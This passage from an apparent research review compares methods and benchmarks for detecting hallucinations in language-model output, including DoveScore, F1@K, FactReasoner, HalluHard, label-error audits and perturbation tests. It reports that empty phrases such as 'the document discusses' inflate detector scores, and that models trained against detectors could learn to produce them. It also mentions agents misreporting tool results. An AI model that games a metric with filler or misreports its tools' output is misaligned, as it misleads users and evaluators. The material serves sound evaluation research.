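| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | atomic claims and the order of events | 65.3% |

GPT-4o-mini did noticeably better with the whole summary than with its atomic claims, so the splitting itself must have destroyed useful information. DoveScore, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps the claims but also checks their sequence. It separates events from descriptions, whose order doesn't matter, and calculates

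DoveScore = α · (share of events supported) · (order score) + (1 − α) · (share of descriptions supported),

where α is the share of claims that are events. The order score is 1 minus the number of reversed pairs of events divided by the number of possible pairs. Suppose a summary has six events and four descriptions, all of them true, but five of the 15 pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its precision is 1.00 and its DoveScore is 0.6 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

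DoveScore beats showing GPT-4o-mini the whole summary by only one point, and does slightly worse when the shuffling is mildest. The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, are also far weaker than current ones, which might do much better with whole texts. The result for atomic claims is more likely to hold for better models, because they cannot recover an order that the pipeline has discarded.

### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

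Precision alone rewards short answers. A model that states one safe fact and stops will score 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also reward a model for the number of supported claims, up to a target K. If an answer contains T claims and S of them are supported, then

- precision = S/T
- recall at K = min(1, S/K)
- F1@K = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if no claim is supported.

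With K = 20, the scores look like this:

| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 2 of 2 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The biography of Mary, 13 of 13 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Despite its three unsupported claims, the longer answer in the first row scores much higher than the flawless two-claim answer. That seems right for a request like "tell me about Mary I". But if the question needs only two facts, K should be 2, which gives the short answer 1.00 and the longer one 0.86.

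F1@K scores are comparable only if they use the same K, because changing this target number of claims can change the results a good deal. In the original tests of SAFE, which *HalluLens* (2025) recounts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. VeriScore sets K for each kind of question to the median number of claims in models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a lower target and higher scores.

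F1@K also favours models that write more. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. One averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while the other averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0. The researchers attributed the difference to length.

The formula shows how strong this incentive is. As long as S is no greater than K, it simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Below the target, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is above half the current F1@K. For the answer with 9 of 12 supported claims, that threshold is 28%, so even a claim that is more likely to be wrong than right can raise the score on average. Adding true but irrelevant claims also raises the score.

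A score can also be accurate when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly flagged claims cancel out. Min and colleagues compared automatic versions of FActScore with their annotators. ChatGPT classified individual claims more accurately than a small Llama model, but most of its errors were unsupported claims it accepted. It therefore overestimated the precision of biographies written by ChatGPT, at 65.1% against the annotators' 58.3%. The Llama model, combined with a second method, made errors in both directions and estimated 58.7%. This combination would be better than ChatGPT for estimating a model's overall precision, but worse for showing a reader which claims to distrust.

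### Facts that the answer leaves out

Recall at K counts supported claims regardless of which facts they state. The biography of Mary could therefore gain recall by adding her date of birth and still not explain how she became queen.

To measure omissions properly, a test needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built such a test, FactRBench, with 1,096 questions. For 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, they collected answers from four language models and kept the supported claims as reference facts. For the other 447, which came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, they extracted the reference facts from highly rated human answers. Recall is the share of reference facts that a model's answer includes.

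One question was why English is not the official language of the United States, given that official documents are in English. Llama 3.1 70B answered that the country has no official language at the federal level, which was true until an executive order of March 2025. Every claim in the answer was supported, but the answer gave no reasons and covered only 34% of the reference facts.

GPT-4o had a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 52.4% over the whole test. Qwen2.5-32B had nearly the same precision, 82.8%, but a lower recall, 44.1%.

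Recall depends on where the reference facts come from. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts taken from language models' answers, including its own, and 17% of those from Reddit. The human answers vary more, and each contains 64 reference facts on average, so a model could give a good answer and still miss most of them. FactRBench also gives every reference fact the same weight, so leaving out the reason a person requested lowers recall no more than leaving out a minor detail.

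### When the search finds nothing

A detector can only check a claim against the evidence it receives. If the search misses the right passage, the detector cannot tell a true claim from an invented one.

Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with the results of a Google search for each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so of the annotated claims that would count against a model, the search results contradicted about 6%.

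Many inconclusive claims connect two things that no single search result mentions together. One example is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Search results covered the parts of this claim but not the connection between them. Song and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether such a claim is a hallucination or just one that the search can't settle.

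Human checkers can also mark a true claim as unsupported when their source omits it. Perplexity's biography of Zamfir Arbore said that he had worked for *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper confirms this, but its article on Arbore does not mention it, and the annotators for FActScore marked the claim as unsupported. The choice of source can matter more than the choice of detector. In one comparison, replacing Wikipedia with Google Search raised the measured precision of the same answers from 0.45 to 0.76.

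### Sharing evidence between claims

A search may also return passages that conflict. FActScore assumes they do not. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and connects claims and passages in a graph.

Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. Each passage starts at 99%, or lower if its source is unreliable. A language model estimates the probability that a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and it can also compare the passages with one another. An algorithm combines all the probabilities and accepts every claim whose final probability is above 50%.

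In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If both passages were certainly reliable, the calculation would be:

- weight for the claim being true: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08
- weight for the claim being false: (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.18
- probability that the claim is true: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31

Allowing for the 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises this probability to only 0.32, so FactReasoner rejects the claim. A third passage doesn't address the claim, but it contradicts the second passage and so makes the second passage's evidence against the claim less credible. Adding the third passage raises the probability to 0.59, and FactReasoner accepts the claim.

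Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that annotators had labelled for FActScore. All the methods below used Llama 3.1 70B and up to three retrieved Wikipedia passages per claim.

| Method | Supported claims per biography | Precision | Average error per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 20 | 0.62 | |
| FActScore | 19 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| VeriScore | 12 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
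| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 13 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 19 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, also comparing passages | 19 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The gain came from sharing evidence between claims. A passage retrieved for one claim often supported another, and the version without sharing missed about six supported claims per biography. Using the probabilities without sharing evidence did worse than FActScore. Comparing passages with each other made no difference here, because most of them agreed. Wikipedia is unusually consistent, so the comparison might matter more when sources conflict.

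Checking each claim against the passages retrieved for every claim takes many more comparisons. A biography with 31 claims and three passages for each can require 31 × 93 = 2,883, whereas FActScore needs 31. Comparing the passages with each other can add more than 8,500.

Marinescu and colleagues also propose a score based on entropy, the average of −P · log P over all claims, where P is the probability that a claim is true. They interpret a value near 0 as a sign of a truthful answer, but the score also approaches 0 when the claims are almost certainly false, so it cannot replace precision. *FactCorrector* (2026), a later system for correcting answers, uses FactReasoner to assess them and still calculates precision and F1@K.

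### HalluHard: citations and full pages

SAFE works from search snippets. Even a good search may return only a few lines from each page, and the sentence that settles a claim may be in a table, a footnote or the middle of a PDF. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to avoid this by requiring the model to cite a source for each factual claim. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model follows each with two more questions.

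Outside programming, the judge works as follows:

1. It extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. It searches for the source in up to five rounds and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the most promising pages, including PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether the text supports the whole claim. If it cannot decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web on its own.

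Reading a cited source in full can reveal evidence that snippets omit. In one example, a model cited a review article for the claim that leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, could contribute to a rare type of particle decay. SAFE had only snippets with a general description of the article and rejected the claim. The HalluHard judge found the relevant discussion in the full text.

Two postgraduates independently checked whether the source supported each of more than 120 claims from ten answers, and they agreed 92.5% of the time. The judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. With so few claims, the judge's lead over the OpenAI model amounts to about four verdicts, but the judge also cost only a third as much.

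The models in the main results date from late 2025. For programming, the figures give the share of answers with an invented package, installation command or function. For the other subjects, they give the share of claims that failed either test.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
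| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

HalluHard measures whether readers could rely on the citations, which is narrower than factuality but easier to verify. Its rates are therefore not rates of false statements. A false claim without a citation is not checked, because the judge never extracts it. A true claim fails if it cites the wrong source, or if the source supports only part of it. The judge once rejected a real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645.

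Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But the cited source still did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. Part of the difference between the models may come from the sources they chose. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which were often available only as PDFs that the models could not open, while Opus cited more encyclopaedic pages.

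Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question also appeared in its later answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer draws on the whole conversation.

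## How well detectors agree with human annotators

Researchers usually test a detector by comparing its output with human labels. In early 2025, the best detectors reached a balanced accuracy of about 77% on a widely used collection of these labels. Two detectors with that score can still flag very different claims, and some of the disagreement between detectors and human labels comes from mistakes in the labels.

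### How people label the test data

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 outputs from six language models on three kinds of task: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record and customer reviews, and summarising a news article. Two annotators independently marked the words in each output that the source contradicted or did not support, and a third person reviewed the output when the two differed considerably. Most of the annotators had degrees in English or communications.

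One model advised readers to book a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The source recommends those weeks for 3D scans, but says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. RAGTruth's annotators marked this as an evident conflict. RAGTruth also has a label for subtle conflicts, such as a word that makes an event sound more serious than it was, and separate labels for evident and subtle additions that have no basis in the source.

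The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an output contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were wrong. Some labels also depend on rules that another team might have set differently. Niu and colleagues followed the grounding rule, which counts true statements as errors if the source doesn't mention them. They also counted it as an error when the model wrote that a restaurant had no outdoor seating but the restaurant's record had no entry for it. They tagged both kinds of case so that other researchers could apply a different rule.

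*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines RAGTruth with ten other datasets. These include news and dialogue summaries, answers from AI search engines, answers to experts' questions, and sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia. Each example consists of a document, a claim (usually one sentence), and a label of supported or not supported. A detector's overall score is its average balanced accuracy across the datasets.

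### Equal scores, different flags

Godbole and Jia tested five detectors on LLM-AggreFact, treating the four parts of RAGTruth as separate datasets, for a total of 14. Bespoke-7B had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77.4%, followed by GPT-4-turbo at 76.2%.

To measure whether the two detectors flagged the same claims, the researchers divided the number of claims both flagged by the number at least one flagged. If each detector flags 100 claims and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. It was lower on datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported.

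Arithmetic explains much of that last result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that each of two detectors catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If their mistakes are independent, both detectors flag 58 of the 262 claims that at least one of them flags, an overlap of 22%. Most of the disagreement comes from false alarms that only one detector raises. Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so they overlap more than this. Even so, two developers who use different detectors to study the same model may get quite different pictures of its errors.

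Averages also hide large differences between kinds of text. In the table, "caught" is the detection rate.

| Dataset | Claims come from | GPT-4-turbo: caught | GPT-4-turbo: false alarms | Bespoke-7B: caught | Bespoke-7B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries by older models | 28.8% | 2.2% | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | dialogue summaries | 40.7% | 3.7% | 52.5% | 8.4% |
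| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions | 53.1% | 31.5% | 66.8% | 46.8% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 74.4% | 14.8% | 86.3% | 15.7% |
| Reveal | steps in models' written reasoning | 83.9% | 7.5% | 85.0% | 6.0% |
| FactCheck-GPT | ChatGPT's answers | 85.5% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 35.3% |

Bespoke-7B catches nine in ten of the unsupported claims in ChatGPT's answers, but also wrongly flags a third of the supported ones. On the older news summaries, it misses most errors but raises few false alarms. Users can't predict this difference from the average score, so Godbole and Jia advise them to first check a detector by hand on their own kind of text. The difference can also distort comparisons between the models that wrote the text.

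### Copied words and distant passages

Godbole and Jia also sorted the claims into five groups by how closely each one follows the wording of its document. They measured this as the share of the claim's word pairs that also occur in the document.

Detectors tended to accept unsupported claims that reused most of the document's wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of these errors. The advice about ultrasounds contains an error of this kind. Nearly all its words come from the source, but the model paired one range of weeks with the purpose of the other.

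All the detectors rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed greatly from the source. For example, "The venue can now seat twice as many people" means the same as "Renovations recently doubled the stadium's seating capacity", but the two share almost no words. A model that explains a document in its own words may therefore get a worse score than one that copies it.

The detectors in this test are now old, and stronger models may rely less on shared words. The result also depends on the labels being right, but annotator mistakes seem likely on sentences copied almost whole from their source.

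Chunking can separate sentences that together support a claim. It raised Bespoke-7B's average false alarm rate from 16.0% to 20.5% and its detection rate from 69.4% to 72.3%. On WiCE, the false alarm rate rose from 15.7% to 35.7%.

### When the label is wrong

When a detector and an annotator disagree, the detector is marked wrong even if the annotator made the mistake. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined how often the label was wrong. They drew examples from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from three others that require more expert knowledge or more complicated reasoning.

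Many claims made no sense alone, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." The researchers used a language model to filter these out, and also dropped claims that nearly copied the document. That left 1,749 examples, which they examined as follows:

1. Four large language models judged each example and explained their verdicts.
2. The researchers set aside the examples on which at least one model disagreed with the human label, about 40% of the total.
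3. Another language model checked whether the explanations were complete, coherent and faithful to the document. This left 344 examples with a well-argued case against the label.
4. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 344, taking about four minutes per example.

Of the 344 cases, the model was wrong in only 68, the label was wrong in 117, and 159 were ambiguous. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of all 1,749 examples, and ambiguous cases made up 9.1%. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases, although a second look showed that some of their disagreements were slips.

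Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples into four main kinds:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document leaves something out or only hints at it | 37.7% | The document gives a person's surname, and the claim gives the full name. |
| Linguistic: the words have more than one reasonable reading | 29.6% | A betting company says that a tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant". The claim says that it apologised. |
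| Knowledge: the check needs a fact from outside the document | 20.1% | A document lists a language's sounds in phonetic symbols. The claim says that they include the Spanish ñ. |
| Numerical: the answer depends on how much rounding to allow | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3, and the claim says 1,000. |

The remaining 2.5% fitted none of these. Better detectors will not settle whether "no offense was meant" is an apology, because the people who build a test have to choose a rule for such cases. Different datasets use different rules.

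The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. They called the cleaned set ClearFacts and the ambiguous set GrayFacts. They tested nine detectors before and after the cleaning, and these five scored highest before it. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Detector | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
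|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B (the same model as Bespoke-7B) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Every score rose by at least seven points, so bad and ambiguous labels had made all the detectors look worse than they were. MiniCheck gained the least and fell from second to fifth.

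The cleaning method probably helped the large models, though. A label was reviewed only if a large language model had disagreed with it, so any wrong label that all four models accepted stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other large models may well make similar judgments. This selection could also explain why o1 scored 9.4 on GrayFacts against the original labels, while MiniCheck scored 30.9. Examples are in GrayFacts because a large model rejected their labels, so other large models are likely to reject them too. The researchers also warn against applying their figure of 16% problem examples to the full datasets, since they had filtered and rebalanced the sample.

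Even with those limits, the cleaning casts doubt on the worst result in Godbole and Jia's test, where both leading detectors caught only about three in ten of the errors in AggreFact-CNN. Many of the errors they seemed to miss may not have been errors. In the sample that Seo and colleagues took from that dataset, unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 after cleaning, and supported ones rose from 47 to 62.

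MiniCheck is also weaker on claims that take complex reasoning to check, and the cleaning did not cause this weakness. On CoverBench, a set of such claims that often involve tables or other structured data, it scored 59.3, while o1 scored 75.1 with nine solved examples in its prompt. On the datasets from LLM-AggreFact, the gap was only about three points. Extra training can narrow the gap on CoverBench. When Seo and colleagues trained a small model on 25,200 more examples that require combining facts, its score there rose from 58.5 to 66.0.

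### Which words are wrong

Bad labels are a bigger problem when annotators have to mark the exact unsupported words. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 outputs from six datasets with such human annotations, covering tasks that include summarization, biography writing and translation. The researchers prompted GPT-5-mini, with reasoning switched on, to copy out the unsupported words.

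It marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked, or 75%. For the other 2,524, Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 decide what had gone wrong:

| Reason for the miss | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Labelling error: the source supports the passage, or the mark itself makes little sense | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation: the output goes further than the source | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
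| Misattribution: the output attaches information to the wrong person, source or case | 7% |
| Subjective language, such as calling a restaurant "cozy" | 3% |

If the 64% is right, the detector missed only about 900 passages, and its detection rate was close to 89%. But no person checked GPT-5.4's decisions, which may be biased toward another OpenAI model over the annotators. Seo and colleagues provide some support for the 64%. Their human reviewers found the model wrong in only a fifth of the disputes they examined, though these disputes were selected for the model's strong arguments. The 75% is also generous, because one shared word is enough to count as a match. When GPT-5-mini marked too much text, it included an average of 23 extra words.

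Specialised detectors did best on data similar to their training data. A Llama-2-13B model trained on RAGTruth scored an F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but 0.323 on those in FaithBench, a newer test. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, scored 0.541 on RAGTruth and 0.387 on FaithBench. Another detector, PsiloQA, scored 0.556 on one set of answers and 0.072 on another. The answer contained an error in 96% of its training examples, and it marked errors in nearly everything.

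### One prediction, many scores

Those F1 scores are hard to interpret. Niu and colleagues earlier reported an F1 of 0.388 for a Llama-2-13B model trained in the same way and tested on the same RAGTruth summaries, less than half of Huang and Lane's 0.835. The gap probably comes from how the scores were averaged. Niu and colleagues measured how many of the wrong characters the detector found. Huang and Lane averaged the scores of separate outputs, and apparently gave full marks whenever an output had no errors and the detector marked none. About 70% of RAGTruth's summaries have no errors, so a detector that never marked anything would score around 0.70 by this method, higher than GPT-5-mini.

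In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) study how benchmarks differ and argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences.

Even with the unit fixed, annotators draw the boundaries differently. One marks only a wrong number, while another marks the whole phrase around it. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English answers from the Mu-SHROOM dataset, each marked by several annotators, and scored each annotator against the majority of the others, as if that annotator were a detector. The average F1 was 0.653 when measured by shared characters and 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly. In Huang and Lane's test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.642 on the same answers. The two scoring methods are not identical, but the detector seems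 to have agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. A much higher score on this dataset might mean only that a detector had learned how this particular group marks errors.

Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving measure, which accepts any mark that falls entirely inside a passage that people marked. They also show that a detector can get a perfect score by marking a single character in each passage, even though its marks cover 3% of the text.

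The origin of the errors also matters. Some benchmarks contain mistakes that models made in ordinary use. Others contain mistakes that were deliberately provoked, for instance by withholding a document the model needed, or inserted into correct text. Belikova and Rykov warn that a good result on inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones, because a detector can learn to recognize traces of the insertion method.

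### Experts check the flags

Researchers can also test a detector without an existing benchmark by having people check what it flagged. Masimov and colleagues did this with their cardiology answers. Of the 606 flags, 284 were on real errors and 235 were the detector's mistakes. Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flags were right, depending on the search method.

Many of the 606 flags repeat, because the researchers ran each question three times with four search methods. The 284 correct flags concern 59 distinct errors, and most of these were near misses:

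| Error | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | 25 | a cut-off, dose or boundary is slightly off |
| Strength or logic | 14 | "should be considered" becomes "is recommended" |
| Class or level | 8 | the answer gives the wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence |
| Population | 6 | a correct rule is applied to too many or too few patients |
| Invented attribution | 6 | the answer cites a part of the guideline that does not contain the statement |

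Errors like these are easy to overlook because the text around them is correct, and they can matter a great deal to a patient near the threshold.

To estimate how many errors the detector had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without knowing how any model had classified them. Five were wrong, but only slightly. Two gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute for a fast heart rhythm instead of the guideline's 170. A third excluded 130 from a blood pressure target that includes it. A fourth raised a recommendation from class IIa to class I, the strongest grade, and the fifth described low-risk exercise as suitable for more patients than the guideline allows.

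The 100 claims deliberately included all 11 that a second model, GPT-5.4, had disputed in a larger sample. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. Since the detector correctly flagged 284 errors, it would have caught roughly four in ten, although the share could be anywhere from under a quarter to three-quarters.

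The detector's false alarm rate was under 2%, far lower than most of the rates in Godbole and Jia's test. But fewer than half of its flags were right, because so few of the claims were wrong. The system then rewrote whatever the detector had flagged, and 15 of the 75 distinct claims flagged by mistake became errors.

The audit is also less reliable on the 235 detector mistakes, because they rest on the researchers' own judgement, whereas the doctor confirmed the real errors. GPT-5.4 reviewed the same claims with the same passages and agreed with the detector on 113 of them. The two models may have misread the guidelines in the same way, but if they were right about all 113, about 66% of the flags would be correct instead of 47%.

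Accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% of other accepted claims, though the 27% is based on only 11 claims. Of the claims flagged with all four search methods, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged with only one. A hospital with little time for checking could start with claims that one detector accepts and another disputes, along with claims flagged with every search method.

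### Which errors detectors catch

When Niu and colleagues compared detectors on RAGTruth's four labels, the detectors found evident conflicts and additions more easily than subtle ones. Seo and colleagues examined the 68 cases in which the model had been wrong. It had overlooked a small detail of the claim in 47% of them and misread the evidence in another 37%.

Errors by agents, which are models that plan a task and use tools to carry it out, are difficult to detect for a different reason. If an agent misreports what a tool returned, for example, a detector has to compare the agent's statement with a long record of earlier steps. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, inserted errors into records of real agents at work and asked 14 models whether each record contained one. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, compared with about 50% for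 guessing.

The table below groups errors by how often detectors catch them. The groups are approximate because the studies used different detectors and measures, and a stronger model could catch some errors more often than the table shows.

| Caught | Kind of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably | Several errors in one answer | The decision model pplx flagged 96% of answers with three or more errors, in Liu and colleagues' test of decision models. |
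| Reliably | Unsupported steps in a model's written reasoning | Bespoke-7B caught 85%, with 6% false alarms (Godbole and Jia). |
| Sometimes | A single error in an answer | In the same test, pplx caught 57% and GPT-6 Sol 91%. |
| Sometimes | An error in text that otherwise copies the source | Detectors caught about half in summaries and long answers (Godbole and Jia). |
| Sometimes | Errors that take complex reasoning to find | MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 59 on CoverBench, and o1 had 75 (Seo and colleagues). |
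| Sometimes | Errors in an agent's record of its work | The best model was right 72% of the time in English (Qiu and colleagues). |
| Seldom | Slightly wrong thresholds and recommendation strengths | One run found 36% to 41% of the known cardiology errors, about two-thirds of which were of this kind (Masimov and colleagues). |
| Seldom | True events in a misleading order | FActScore did no better than guessing in Zheng and colleagues' test. |

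## What happens when the text or the reference is deliberately altered

Comparing a detector with human labels gives an average over many texts, and the result is only as reliable as the labels. Another approach is to change one thing in a single text, where the effect on the truth is clear, and check whether the detector's score changes as it should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is a tool that tests LLM judges this way. A judge should change its decision when an edit reverses the meaning, and keep it when an edit affects only the wording or formatting.

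The claim that the Tijuana Stadium holds 3,000 people, checked against a document in which a capacity of 1,500 has doubled, shows what to expect from each kind of change:

| Change | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | "holds 5,000" becomes "holds 3,000" | rise |
| Plant an error | "holds 3,000" becomes "holds 4,000" | fall |
| Reword the claim | "holds 3,000" becomes "has room for 3,000" | stay the same |
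| Add an empty phrase | "The document discusses" follows the claim | stay the same |
| Alter the reference | the old capacity becomes 2,000 | fall for "holds 3,000" |

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran such tests on six detectors: QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, a small MiniCheck model, UniEval (a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary), and GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted as an LLM judge.

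### Easy cases and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace first tested how well a detector could do using only superficial cues, without altering any text. They trained a small neural network, which had no way to check claims, to predict human labels from features such as the number of word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, the proportion of its words that don't appear in the source, and how much shorter it is than the source.

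They then used it to sort new examples by difficulty. An example was easy if the network predicted its label correctly and with confidence, hard if the network was wrong and not close to undecided, and medium otherwise. All six detectors did best on the easy examples and worst on the hard ones. Performance fell sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

This fits the bias towards copied wording that Godbole and Jia found, but the hard group probably also contains many bad labels. If an annotator wrongly marks a nearly copied sentence as unsupported, the network will predict the opposite label with high confidence, and the example will count as hard. Seo and colleagues found wrong labels in largely the same datasets, so part of the drop may come from annotation errors.

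### Real corrections and harmless rewording

For the second test, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT model rewrite the summaries without changing the facts, for instance by paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or swapping in synonyms. A good detector should raise its score for the corrected version but keep it the same for the rewrites.

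Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished corrections from irrelevant additions. QuestEval and SummaC did not score corrected summaries meaningfully higher. The other trained detectors did respond to corrections, but they often responded as much or more to the addition of an irrelevant sentence from the source.

Adding a true sentence to a summary that contains an error can reasonably raise its score, but correcting the error should raise it more. If one of two sentences is wrong, half the summary is supported. Adding a true sentence raises that share to two-thirds, while correcting the error raises it to 100%. If a detector rewarded both changes equally, a model could hide an error by surrounding it with copied text.

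MiniCheck and UniEval also often gave lower scores when a rewrite used negation to express the same fact. For example, one summary said that an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said that the author did not realise the test was not on that day.

A model wrote these harmless versions, and Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked them, so some may contain new errors that a detector was right to penalise. The choice of model may also have favoured the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same family as the rewriter and is perhaps less likely to penalise a related model's rewrites.

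### Empty phrases that raise the score

To test whether someone could deliberately inflate a score, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in the summaries each detector scored highest. They used these pairs to build the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence endorsing the summary, "The summary entails the information the document discusses", and adapted its wording to each detector.

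These phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries with SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck when they were used in place of a summary. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. This increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones.

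Ramprasad and Wallace picked out these striking examples:

| Detector | Claim | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding has benefits for confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
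| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the phrase changes the verdict on the first three claims from unsupported to supported and brings the fourth claim's score close to the threshold.

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the score in the last column is the average of the two scores before it. Using the lowest sentence score instead would leave MiniCheck's verdict on the water claim at 0.005. VeriScore's extraction step should also discard the phrase before it reaches the detector. Neither remedy explains why a sentence fragment with no factual content scores 0.98.

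The LLM judge was the most resistant to the phrases, which hardly changed its scores. QuestEval also resisted them, but it had failed to respond to real corrections too, so its stable scores are little evidence of robustness.

Ramprasad and Wallace argue that the other detectors should handle even summaries like these, which nobody writes and their training may not have covered, because developers offer the detectors for any document and any summary. Such phrases could also appear in practice if a model is trained to score highly on a detector, since the training would reward the model for producing them. The result for the LLM judge comes from a single small model from 2024. Stronger judges may well resist these phrases too, but they could have weaknesses that phrases chosen from summaries would not reveal.

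### Long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the rewording test on longer texts. Its 711 summaries covered science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments, and groups of computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o changed each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning.

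None of the six detectors was a prompted LLM judge. They included Bespoke-7B and BARTScore, which scores a summary by how likely a language model would be to write it from the source. These are the average scores for the court judgments, with five of the seven changes:

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
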